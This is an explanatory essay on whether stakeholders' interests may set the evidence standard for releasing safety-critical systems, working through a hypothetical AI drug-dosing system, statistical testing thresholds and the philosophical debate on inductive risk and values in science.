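# May stakeholder interests set the standard of evidence for releasing a safety-critical system?

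## What a release decision asks of the evidence

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people or destroy significant property. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for artificial intelligence (AI), takes this definition from engineering. Aircraft and nuclear reactors are safety-critical, and so are the most capable AI systems in some of their uses. The release decision is the choice to put such a system into use, restrict it or withhold it, and whoever makes it has to decide whether the system is safe enough. For AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as the release of a standalone model, an application or a service, and adds that some regulatory frameworks require companies to give their reasons for going ahead. A company also makes a release decision when it puts a new model to work on its own servers, since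 a failure there can also do harm.

Tests rarely settle whether a system is safe enough to release. Suppose a developer has an AI system that approves drug doses in hospitals, tests it on 200 prescriptions picked at random from hospital records, and finds no dangerous error. That is reassuring, but a system that makes a dangerous error on one prescription in a hundred would still have about a 13% chance of making none in 200 trials (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13).

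The developer can therefore make two errors. It can release an unsafe system that harms patients, or it can withhold a safe one, which deprives patients of a useful check on their prescriptions and the developer of revenue. In *An Introduction to Values and Science*, the opening chapter of a philosophical handbook, Elliott and Richards describe the same pair of errors for scientists who study a possibly deadly chemical. A false alarm brings needless and costly regulation, while a false reassurance brings preventable deaths. Philosophers call the danger of such errors inductive risk. With a fixed body of evidence, any rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common, so reducing both requires more or better evidence.

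### Threshold, standard and reading

People who argue over whether 200 clean trials are enough may be disagreeing about quite different things.

Stakeholders may disagree about the risk threshold, the highest level of risk they will tolerate. Regulators in older industries often state it as a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US aviation rules allow at most one failure per billion flight-hours that would prevent safe flight and landing. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

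Stakeholders may also agree on the risk threshold but disagree about the evidence standard, which is how strong the evidence must be before they accept that the risk is below the threshold. People often express this standard as a confidence level. At 95% confidence, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold would have at most a 5% chance of passing every trial. The table gives the number of independent, failure-free trials required for each combination of threshold and confidence level.

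| Risk threshold (failures per use) | 80% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

With a threshold of 1%, the developer's 200 trials pass at 80% confidence and fail at 95%. If the developer relaxes the threshold to 2%, they pass at 95% too.

The remaining disagreement is about what the trials show, regardless of what anyone stands to gain from them. Testing 200 prescriptions may not amount to 200 independent trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that test designers often write many prompts from one template, so the answers resemble each other. If the prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 200 trials provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. The tests may also differ from real use.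 Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary traffic, and the prompts may be closer to what attackers send. Still, a clean result on one kind of input puts no limit on the failure rate for another kind unless something links the two.

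The same clean test record can support very different claims. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, model an AI agent that must pass four steps to complete a dangerous task. Testers try each step ten times, and every attempt fails. If a failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the steps it has passed, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Which figure applies depends on how the agent will work after release, not on what stakeholders prefer.

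A developer that wants its system to pass can change the safety threshold, the standard of evidence or the interpretation of the results. Someone who reads only that "testing found the system safe" cannot tell which of these the developer changed.

### The break-even rule

Where might a threshold of 1% come from? The simplest answer weighs the benefit of success against the cost of failure. Let *b* be the benefit of each use that goes well, *l* the loss from each failure and *p* the share of uses that fail. An average use then brings a benefit of (1 − *p*)*b* and a loss of *pl*. Withholding the system brings neither, so release pays when

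(1 − *p*)*b* > *pl*, which is the same as *p* < *b*/(*b* + *l*).

With *b* = 1 and *l* = 99, the limit is 1/100, or 1%. If each failure were ten times as bad, the limit would fall to about 0.1%, and the table shows how that would change the amount of testing required.

Doctors have used a rule of this form for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) asked how probable a disease must be before a physician should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their result that treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Withholding a system is like treating a patient, because it helps if the system is dangerous and does harm if the system is sound. Substituting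 *l* for *B* and *b* for *H* gives the limit above.

The stakes can also set the standard of evidence. Kaur treats release as a bet on whether the system is acceptably safe. If releasing an unsafe system is *L* times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should release only when the odds that the system is unsafe are no higher than 1 to *L*. If *L* is 100 and the odds are even before testing, the developer needs 915 trials without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

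Someone who cares only about the average outcome does not strictly need a separate standard of evidence, because her calculation uses only the average of the failure rates she thinks possible. If she starts out regarding every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 99 clean trials bring that average below 1%, whereas a 95% standard requires 299. A person who insists on 299 either started with a more pessimistic view of the system or gives extra weight to the chance of being badly wrong, and she cannot determine how much extra weight is right from *b* and *l* alone.

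The rule also makes three assumptions that can fail in a release decision. First, it treats *p* as known. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this is usually a simplification, since experts have made mistakes before and a rational decision-maker should allow for another. Second, it assumes that the size of the loss does not depend on the probability. In a hospital, pharmacists may stop checking the dosing system's work as it gets more reliable, so that each remaining error does more damage. Third, it leaves out the option of gathering more evidence. Pauker and Kassirer used two thresholds for this reason, between which the physician should test further before choosing. A developer could similarly run more trials or release the system to one ward under supervision.

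Catastrophic losses strain the rule much more. It works by averaging, so the gains from many good uses offset the occasional failure, but an irreversible loss may leave no later uses to offset it. The number of uses also matters. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) stresses that a released model often handles orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried. At one failure in 100,000 uses, a million uses bring ten failures on average, and for some harms a single failure is too many. Testing helps little at such rates. By Kaur's figures, a model with that failure rate would pass a 520-prompt test without a failure 99.5% of the time, and reducing that chance below 5% would take 299,572 failure-free trials.

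Some regulators therefore set stricter limits on large accidents than expected deaths alone would justify. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear rule, which allows an accident that kills 10 people a yearly probability of at most one in 100,000 and lowers that limit with the square of the number of deaths. An accident that kills 1,000 people must be 10,000 times less likely under this rule, whereas keeping expected deaths constant would require it to be only 100 times less likely.

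### Who decides, who gains and who bears the harm

The letters *b* and *l* also do not show whose benefit and whose loss they measure. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people into those who decide on a risk, those who benefit from it and those it threatens. One person can fill several of these roles, and Hansson looks for ethically problematic combinations. A patient who chooses an operation fills all three. Djulbegovic and colleagues therefore let the patient's own preferences move the treatment threshold. If she counts the harms of treatment as twice as bad relative to those of the disease, the disease must be twice as probable before she should accept treatment.

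The developer of the dosing system decides whether to release it and gains from the release, while patients bear most of the harm. Suppose the developer bears only 9 of the loss of 99 per failure, through compensation and cancelled contracts, and collects the whole benefit of 1. Counting only its own stakes, it breaks even at a failure rate of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, which is ten times the limit when everyone's stakes are counted. For a person who bears some of the harm and gets none of the benefit, the limit is zero.

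A stakeholder's interest is what they stand to gain or lose from the decision. Interests differ from values, which Elliott and Richards define as concepts that reflect our ideals, preferences or goals. An investor who would gain a lot from an early launch may still vote for delay because they value caution, and a retired engineer with nothing at stake may hold strong views on how many deaths are tolerable. The philosophical literature mostly discusses values. Even if ethical values may set the standard of evidence, it does not follow that a company's expected revenue may set it too.

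### Arguing that a system is safe

In many industries the developer presents its reasoning in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case for the dosing system might set the objective that dangerous errors occur on fewer than 1% of prescriptions, and limit its scope to adult wards with a pharmacist on call. The trial records would be its evidence, and the argument would have to explain why results on 200 old prescriptions are a good guide to how the system will perform on next year's.

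Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise. This assumption places the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. At a 95% standard, the 200 trials establish neither that the error rate is below 1% nor that it is above. The system therefore stays out of the hospital if the developer carries the burden, but goes in on the same evidence if an objector has to prove danger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how US nuclear regulation puts the burden on the designer, who must show that a large core meltdown is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes the same arrangement for companies that build high-risk AI.

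Interests can also influence the decision without anyone's approval. Wishful thinking means accepting a claim because one would like it to be true, as when a project manager concludes that the system must be fine because the company could not survive a delay. Motivated reasoning, which is harder to spot, means searching for, weighing or questioning evidence in a way that favours a wanted conclusion, often without noticing. If the dosing system had failed two trials, its engineers might have searched only those two for faults in the test software, found some, and discarded both results without checking the trials it passed for the same faults.

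Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate, and recommend fixing the threshold in advance. They concede that a fixed threshold gives companies a reason to produce lower estimates instead. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for judging changes to AI agents, warns that a deployer could pick the loss value or the safety margin that favours approval, and its registered runs used a decision rule declared before anyone read the results. By contrast, a hospital that openly accepts 80% confidence because its patients are dying of dosing errors now bases its standard of evidence on the stakes, and it need not believe anything false about the trials.

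### The question and the main answers

Whether that hospital or the developer may do this depends on three questions. May stakeholders' interests determine how much evidence is enough? May those interests also bear on what the evidence shows? And whose interests count, given that the people who decide are often not the ones harmed?

Philosophers of science have mainly argued about the first two, and Elliott and Richards describe the main positions:

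- Defenders of the value-free ideal hold that moral, political and commercial values should play no part in judging whether the evidence supports a claim such as "this system is safe", though they may guide what people do with the answer.
- Heather Douglas holds that values may help to settle whether the evidence is sufficient but must never serve as evidence themselves, a position close to the lexical priority of evidence, the rule that evidence wins whenever it conflicts with values.
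- Matt Brown holds that values can sometimes act as evidence, and so count against other evidence, as long as they do not fix the outcome of the inquiry in advance.

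## The view that evidence should be judged without regard to interests

Under the value-free ideal, the hospital and the developer may disagree about whether to release the dosing system, but what they stand to gain or lose must not affect what they take the 200 clean trials to show. The ideal covers only the core of scientific work, where scientists collect data, choose models and judge whether a hypothesis is true. Dressel notes in *Inductive risk* that the ideal's defenders let values guide which questions scientists study, what scientists may do to human subjects and how other people use the findings. They also accept epistemic values, such as simplicity and explanatory power, because these are meant to help scientists find the truth.

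Dressel traces the ideal to a worry about wishful thinking and a worry that scientists who build their own values into a finding impose them on everyone who relies on it. If assessors round up the system's error rate without saying so because they care a great deal about patient safety, a hospital that is losing patients to human dosing errors can no longer choose for itself how cautious to be.

In 1953, Richard Rudner challenged the ideal of judging evidence without regard to interests. He argued that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Defenders of the ideal have answered him in several ways.

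### Reporting a probability

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (MacGillivray, 2019) summarises his reply as saying that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead, so they never have to judge whether a claim is certain enough to treat as true. Whoever acts on the scientists' report makes that judgement.

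Suppose the assessors of the dosing system start by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 200 clean trials, they should be about 87% sure that the rate is below 1% (1 − 0.99^201). Given the same report, a hospital that wants to be 80% sure can go ahead, and a regulator that wants to be 95% sure can refuse.

Rudner anticipated this answer. Reporting a probability of 87% means accepting a claim about the probability, and that claim may also be wrong. *For Values in Science*, Brown's review of the debate, describes the result as a regress. The assessors could add that they are 90% sure of the 87%, but the 90% is open to the same doubt. The problem is also practical, because different methods give different probabilities. If the test prescriptions are so similar that 200 trials count as only 105 independent ones, as in Kaur's correction for grouped prompts, the 87%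 falls to 66%. Someone has to decide how much similarity to assume, and a mistake in either direction will hurt somebody.

MacGillivray finds the regress unpersuasive, because a person who is unsure about a probability can average over the possibilities. Assessors who find both ways of counting the trials equally plausible would report about 76%. They can also say how confident they are in that figure, which he describes as standard practice in the UN climate panel's assessments. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, agrees that Jeffrey's critics have not refuted him. Averaging stops the regress, but the assessors still have to choose the weights, and different weights would have given the hospital a different number.

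Heather Douglas points out that scientists have to pick a model and classify ambiguous data before they can calculate any probability, and that they cannot leave these decisions to the people who read the report. Researchers studying dioxin, a toxic chemical, had to choose between a model in which it causes cancer only above a certain dose and one in which the risk rises in proportion to the dose from zero. The studies were too small to show which was right. The assessors of the dosing system could face a similar choice. Suppose the system approved a dose slightly above the recommended maximum in one of the 200 trials, and two pharmacists disagree about whether it was dangerous. If the assessors count it as an error, the probability that the error rate is below 1% drops from 87% to 60%.

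Henschen treats such doubts as part of the total uncertainty about the final hypothesis, so scientists can add them up and report the sum. Brown objects that this adds up only the probabilities, while a mistake made along the way can have different consequences from one at the end. For instance, if the assessors wrongly classify the borderline dose as harmless, other hospitals may copy the classification into their own guidelines, whatever happens to the dosing system.

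### Believing and acting

Isaac Levi made another objection in 1960. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) explain in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that, on Levi's analysis, Rudner's conclusion follows only if accepting a hypothesis as true is the same as choosing to act on it. People often do one without the other. A hospital board may believe that the system is safe and still keep it off the wards because the consequences of being wrong are so bad. Engineers design with Newton's mechanics although they know it is strictly false, and officials sometimes act on weak evidence because waiting would do harm.

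Uygun Tunç and Tunç apply the same distinction to publishing. In their view, a scientific report is a kind of speech, and its authors owe readers an honest account of their methods and uncertainties. People who act on the report have a separate duty to assess what is at stake and defend how they weighed it.

Brown replies that science reaches the public as assertions, and that making an assertion is an action with consequences. The assessors' private beliefs matter far less to patients than their decision whether to put a claim into a report that the hospital will rely on.

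Levi's distinction works best when a report covers only the evidence. A safety case also concludes that the system is safe enough, so whoever signs it is judging how much risk is tolerable as well as what the trials show. Someone who agrees with Levi should therefore want the assessors to sign only the part about the trials.

### Hedging

Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can qualify their claims until nothing is left to dispute. If the 200 trials were independent and resemble real prescriptions, they support the claim that the error rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence, though they do not prove that it is below 1%. People can accept this qualified claim without weighing harms and benefits, just as they can accept that coal burns, an example Dressel takes from Betz.

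Betz also argues on democratic grounds that scientists should hedge. In a passage Dressel quotes, he warns that people would lose personal autonomy if findings were "soaked with moral assumptions". MacGillivray shares the concern. He points out that scientists have no special expertise in moral reasoning and, as a group, do not represent the society their judgements would affect.

Hedging can make a statement less useful, however. The statement that the error rate lies between 0 and 100% is certainly true but useless to the hospital. Brown argues that scientists must trade certainty against usefulness, and that the right balance depends on what happens to people if the advice is wrong or too vague to use. He cites Kevin Elliott's principle that scientists should not pass the buck, meaning that they can do harm by withholding a judgement that decision-makers need. The careful statement about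 the dosing system partly withholds such a judgement, because its "if" leaves open the hardest question, whether old prescriptions resemble next year's. The assessors probably know more about that than the hospital board does.

Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply to the democratic argument in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*. They agree that scientists should not impose their personal values, but think scientists could use values that the public or its representatives have endorsed. If they are right, Betz's argument is a reason to be careful about whose values enter an assessment, but not a reason to exclude all values.

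### Why scientific thresholds are where they are

Scientists use thresholds for evidence even when they hedge their conclusions. Psychologists and economists usually call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Critics of the value-free ideal argue that only social values could justify choosing 5% over 1% or 10%.

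Uygun Tunç and Tunç answer that science has its own reasons for setting a standard of evidence. They imagine a dart player who hits the bullseye with six of ten darts and only then announces that six hits make a sharpshooter. That standard is arbitrary, and scientists avoid this problem by agreeing on a shared standard in advance. Studies with a feminist or a conservative slant must meet the same 5% significance level. Particle physicists use a far stricter level than psychologists, but Uygun Tunç and Tunç attribute this to differences in typical sample sizes and in the share of tested hypotheses that are true.

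When fewer of the hypotheses a field tests are true, a larger share of its reported findings are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, detect 80% of real effects and wrongly report effects for 5% of the rest. If 100 of the hypotheses are true, the researchers will report 80 correct findings and 45 false ones. If only 10 are true, they will report 8 correct findings and about 50 false ones. A field that tests such unlikely hypotheses needs a stricter significance level, even if nobody outside science cares about the results.

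Uygun Tunç and Tunç admit that no argument singles out exactly 5%. They regard "well enough supported" as a vague term, like "tall", which people use sensibly without knowing exactly where it begins. Social values would not make it more precise. Suppose researchers studying whether a drug causes breast cancer relax the level to 9% because they think missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They cannot explain why a result at 8.99% should count and one at 9.01% should not, just as their colleagues cannot explain why the line should fall at exactly 5%. They will also raise more false alarms, and other scientists will find it harder to combine their results with findings that meet the usual standard.

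Uygun Tunç and Tunç's main objection is that if values may influence the standard of evidence, something must limit how far they can shift it. If the standard is loose enough, researchers can find support for almost anything, including the claim that listening to a particular Beatles song makes people younger. An industry can also dismiss any evidence of harm if the standard tolerates enough missed effects. Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that a limit based on evidence alone would restore the value-free ideal, while having no limit would let values settle the conclusion. A regulator could escape this dilemma by setting a limit for openly ethical reasons. The two would object that no neutral test shows whose ethics are right, but every law about risk has that problem.

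Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) base their case for this view on reliability in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (revision posted January 2026). They argue that a scientific claim is justified if the procedure behind it is reliable, even though a reliable procedure will sometimes get a single case wrong. They treat value-freedom as an ideal for controlling errors across a whole community over the long run.

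A hospital has to decide a single case. Later research may correct a false finding about the dosing system, but that will not help patients the system has already harmed. Brown makes a similar point against other defenders of the ideal who appeal to the long run, since much scientific advice is needed sooner. Uygun Tunç and Tunç can accept this, because they distinguish when data count as evidence from how much evidence justifies an action. They allow policymakers to act on weak evidence or to demand more than researchers do. So even if they are right about science, stakeholders' interests may still set the standard of evidence for release, as long as those interests don't change what the assessors report as a finding.

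### Separating the assessment from the decision

MacGillivray thinks Rudner's followers have an outdated picture of regulation, in which scientists declare a product safe or unsafe and regulators then ban the unsafe ones. The Delaney Clause, an American food law, worked this way. Under it, no additive found to cause cancer could count as safe. The law became untenable when chemists and toxicologists discovered that food contains many more carcinogens than expected, some far more potent than others. Most regulators now ask how large a risk is and what they would achieve by acting on it.

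He therefore gives assessors and decision-makers separate jobs. Assessors describe what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad the results would be. They also report how uncertain they are. Where the evidence does not settle which model or number to use, they show the results of using several. Decision analysts then list the available actions, put values on the outcomes and rank the actions by an agreed rule.

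One reason for this separation is that the harm from an error depends on the action taken. If assessors overestimate the risk of a flood, a town that builds a levee wastes money, while a town that resettles its people uproots them needlessly. Assessors cannot adjust a single estimate to suit both towns. Others may also reuse the estimate later for purposes nobody foresaw.

For the dosing system, the assessors could give the hospital three readings of the trials, because they cannot settle whether the trials were independent or whether the borderline dose was dangerous. The hospital then assigns values to the outcomes. On a general ward, a correct approval counts as 1 and a dangerous error as −99, as before. On a ward for frail patients, a dangerous error counts as −199. The table shows the average value per use of the system on each ward.

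| Reading of the trials | Average error rate | Net benefit, general ward | Net benefit, frail ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 independent trials, no error | 0.50% | +0.50 | +0.01 |
| Worth 105 independent trials, no error | 0.93% | +0.07 | −0.87 |
| 200 independent trials, one error | 0.99% | +0.01 | −0.98 |

On the general ward, release is worthwhile under every reading, though only just if the borderline dose was an error. On the frail ward, it is barely worthwhile even under the most favourable reading, and not under any other. The hospital might start with the general ward and run more trials before going further. The assessors don't need to know that the frail ward exists. But if they had reported only the top row, their choice of reading would have determined whether the system was released on that ward.

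In their reply to MacGillivray, Hicks and colleagues grant that his criticism works against versions of Rudner's argument that depend on hypothesis tests. They deny that formal methods remove the underlying problem, because someone still has to decide which models to include, how many to run and which data to trust. A report can easily include three readings of the evidence, but ten open yes-or-no questions would produce 1,024 combinations, and the assessors would have to leave most of them out. They could drop the least plausible ones, but they would still have to decide how implausible a combination must be to be dropped. A 2% chance that the tests missed a whole class of errors may not be worth mentioning in a report on a spam filter, but omitting it from a report on a system that approves drug doses could lead to deaths.

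Hicks and colleagues also point out that decision analysis makes its own simplifying assumptions, for example when it puts human health, economic output and ecosystem condition on one scale. MacGillivray accepts that assessors can rarely describe every uncertainty formally. When they understand a risk very poorly, he considers calculating a single best policy an act of faith, and instead suggests precautionary rules, policies that do reasonably well across many outcomes, or acting in stages.

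In many areas of regulation, laws and conventions already specify which model assessors should use or how they should weigh different kinds of evidence when the science is unclear. MacGillivray's more important concession is that, if anyone has a duty to weigh the consequences of error in such choices, it is the institutions that write these rules. The individual assessor then doesn't have to make the value judgement, but it still affects the assessment. Hicks and colleagues want institutions to play a similar part, as ethics boards do for research on human subjects, provided the people who write the rules recognise that they are weighing harms. On either view, an assessor who works for the developer should not adjust an estimate to suit the launch date.

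### What a perfect reasoner would do

Some of these difficulties arise because real assessors run out of time or make mistakes. Dressel asks whether values would still matter to a scientist without such failings. He imagines one who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the advancement of science first. She has to decide whether to use a certain model in a study, and cannot be certain that it will give true results. If she uses it, she may reach a truth or make an error. If she does not, she may miss a truth or avert an error. She should use the model when the probability of true results is higher than

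*t* = (*A* − *E*) / [(*A* − *E*) + (*R* − *M*)],

where *A* is the value of an averted error, *E* of an error, *R* of a true result and *M* of a missed truth. Each value combines the effects on science, which get a weight of *T*, with the effects on everything else, which get 1 − *T*. The value-free ideal requires *T* = 1.

Suppose a true result is worth 1 to science, an error is worth −1, and a missed truth or an averted error is worth 0. A researcher who counts only these scientific values (*T* = 1) should use the model if it is more than 50% likely to give true results. Suppose also that outside science a true result is worth 1 but an error is worth −99. If she gives these outside effects a tenth of the weight, the threshold rises to about 92%.

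Dressel concludes that a perfect scientist can be value-free, because nothing forces her to give any weight to effects outside science. But he thinks she should let those effects decide when both options are equally good for science. If she rolled a die instead, she would risk losing a benefit she could have had without any loss to science. When one option is clearly better for science, she should take it, since by definition she puts science first. Ties are more common than one might expect, because the evidence often supports only a range of probabilities, such as 30% to 40%, and near-ties count as well. Brown treats the value-free ideal as all or nothing, so for him even letting values break ties amounts to rejecting it.

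Much of this result comes from the assumption that she puts science first. People who assess a dosing system have a different job, helping a hospital avoid harm, and it is not obvious that they should favour scientific progress when the two conflict. Dressel is less strict about real scientists, who should normally use values only to break ties but may choose the scientifically worse option if the benefit outside science is significantly greater than the loss. They should then take the relative weights from published guidelines, and they must present the choice as an ethical one. Assessors who count the borderline dose as an error because patients could die would have to give that as their reason, and the hospital could then ask for the other figure.

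Dressel also warns that values can overwhelm the evidence even if they only set the threshold. When the stakes are unequal enough, the threshold can become so high that no evidence will meet it, or so low that any evidence will. If an error does a million times as much harm as a true result does good, and only the outside effects count, his formula requires a probability of 99.9999%, which hardly any study could establish.

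## The view that interests may set the standard but never count as evidence

Many critics of the value-free ideal worry about wishful thinking as much as its defenders do. They accept that a hospital may demand more trials of the dosing system because dangerous errors kill patients, but they deny that the deaths the hospital fears, or the revenue the developer hopes for, are evidence of how often the system makes such errors.

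### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, looked for a value judgement in scientific procedure itself, one that defenders of the ideal could not dismiss. Others had already pointed out that scientists make value judgements when they choose which problems to study, but defenders had replied that this choice comes before the science begins. Rudner's first premise was that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Since the evidence is never complete, scientists must decide how much is enough, and to do that they must judge how bad, in the ordinary ethical sense, a mistake would be.

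Rudner's examples came from factory quality control. We should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this.

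Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses and should only report probabilities. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. People who sign a safety case are in a similar position. They do accept the hypothesis that the system is safe enough to use.

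The philosopher Carl Hempel named inductive risk in a 1965 essay, which Douglas quotes in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Hempel argued that nobody can say what makes a good rule for accepting hypotheses without first deciding how good or bad it would be to accept or reject a true hypothesis, and to accept or reject a false one. But he also held that a value judgement can neither support nor undermine the hypothesis itself. On his view, the possible deaths of patients help to settle whether 200 clean trials are enough evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but they are not evidence about the error rate itself.

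Hempel was thinking of the final step, when scientists accept or reject a hypothesis. Douglas applies the same reasoning to their earlier choices about methods, data and interpretation, which policymakers often don't hear about. She assumes that scientists are as responsible as anyone else for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. Non-scientific values play no role only where there is almost no chance of error, or where an error would affect nobody outside the field, as in research on beams of atoms.

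### Who pays for errors about dioxin

Douglas illustrates this with studies in which toxicologists gave dioxin to rats to see whether it caused cancer. Regulators use such studies to set limits on people's exposure. False alarms in the studies make the limits too strict, which costs industry money, while missed effects make them too loose, which harms public health.

Researchers shift the burden of error between industry and the public whenever they change the significance level. At a stricter level, they need a bigger difference between dosed and undosed rats before they blame dioxin for the tumours. Industry then faces fewer false alarms, while the public faces a greater risk that researchers will miss a real danger. Studying more rats would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas reports that even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

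The researchers also had to decide what counted as a tumour. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists examined its slides of female rat livers for the original study, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify some of the slides, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after their review.

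None of this proves that the paper industry's interests influenced the 1990 count. Pathologists had adopted a new classification system in the mid-1980s, which was a scientific reason to look again. But pathologists will miss some cancers if they call every borderline growth harmless, and raise some false alarms if they call every one malignant. Douglas concludes that they should consider which mistake would be worse.

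Blinding the pathologists to which rats had received dioxin might not avoid this. Douglas supports such blinding because it stops people from seeing what they want to see. It also spreads mistakes evenly across the groups if borderline growths are equally common in all of them. But in this study, most of those growths occurred at the two higher doses, where the liver also showed acute damage that a pathologist could recognise under the microscope.

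Her advice has a drawback when several people handle the evidence in turn. If the pathologist leans towards caution, and a regulator who doesn't know this adds a safety margin, industry pays for the same precaution twice. The pathologist can prevent this by reporting how many growths were borderline and how classifying them differently would change the total.

The results also left open whether low doses were safe. The 50 rats given the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats. But if that dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, there would still be about a 60% chance of seeing no extra cancers in a group of 50 (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). However, eight of the nine cancerous livers at the middle dose showed acute damage, which toxicologists generally expect only above a certain dose. If the damage caused the cancers, a low dose might cause none. Countries that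 assumed that some dose was safe set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

### Direct and indirect roles

Douglas distinguishes two roles that values can play in a decision, rather than concluding that scientists may believe whatever would be best for society. Values play a direct role when someone chooses or rejects an option because of what it is meant to bring about. They play an indirect role when someone considers the consequences of a mistaken choice and demands more or less evidence accordingly.

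Values can legitimately play a direct role in deciding which research to do and which technologies to use. An ethics board may forbid an experiment because it would hurt the subjects, however much scientists would learn from it. A society may also reject a technology that works as intended. But when scientists judge what the evidence shows, Douglas allows values only an indirect role, because wanting something to be true is no reason to think that it is.

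A release decision includes both kinds of judgement. A hospital board that objects to machines approving drug doses may keep the system off the wards for that reason alone, even if the system never makes a mistake. Its values then play a direct role in the decision. But the board may not treat the same objection as evidence that the error rate is above 1%. Likewise, a developer may want to sell the system because it will earn money, but the expected income is not evidence that the system works.

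### The gap argument

Other philosophers reach a similar view by starting from the fact that data do not show by themselves what they are evidence for. *The Error Is in the Gap* (ChoGlueck 2018) takes an example from Helen Longino, the philosopher who developed the argument most fully. Red spots on a child's stomach are evidence of measles only if one also assumes, for instance, that measles causes such spots. When the evidence does not settle which assumption to make, people have to fill the gap with something else, and the early twentieth-century philosopher Otto Neurath even considered drawing lots to do so.

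Longino argued that scientists often fill the gap with assumptions that reflect their values. Elliott's *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* gives the example of anthropologists who studied whether hunting or gathering mattered more in human evolution. The evidence did not settle the question, and feminist critics in the 1980s argued that their colleagues' assumptions had drawn attention to hunting, which those colleagues took to be men's work.

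This example shows only that values influence scientists, and a defender of the value-free ideal could reply that the anthropologists should have suspended judgement. Elliott cites Justin Biddle's answer that scientists face such gaps too often to suspend judgement every time. A hospital that refused to assume anything about next year's prescriptions, for example, could not use any test results.

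*Values in Science beyond Underdetermination and Inductive Risk* (Brown 2013) describes one version of the argument, in which scientists may use values to choose between hypotheses. When several hypotheses fit the evidence, they may choose the one whose acceptance would do the most good or the least harm. Suppose the assessors of the dosing system cannot tell whether old prescriptions resemble next year's. On this version, they could assume that the prescriptions differ in important ways, because wrongly assuming a difference would do less harm than wrongly assuming a resemblance.

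As ChoGlueck explains, Longino leaves this choice to a community in which people with different assumptions criticise one another, rather than to each scientist's conscience. An assumption that everyone shares is more dangerous because it may go unnoticed. If everyone who assesses the dosing system works for its developer, they may all assume that hospital staff will use it as the manual instructs.

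ChoGlueck treats the argument from inductive risk as a special case of the gap argument. In both, the evidence does not fully determine the conclusion, so values help settle it. In the argument from inductive risk, values help determine how much evidence is enough to accept a given hypothesis, while in the gap argument they can also help determine which hypothesis or background assumption to accept. The gap argument therefore gives stakeholders more influence and is harder to reconcile with Douglas's rule that values must not be reasons for a conclusion.

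### Evidence comes first

Brown points out that both arguments assume the evidence is fixed and values may settle only what the evidence leaves open. He calls this assumption the lexical priority of evidence. Scientists who accept it need not finish collecting evidence before they think about values, but they must follow the evidence whenever the two conflict.

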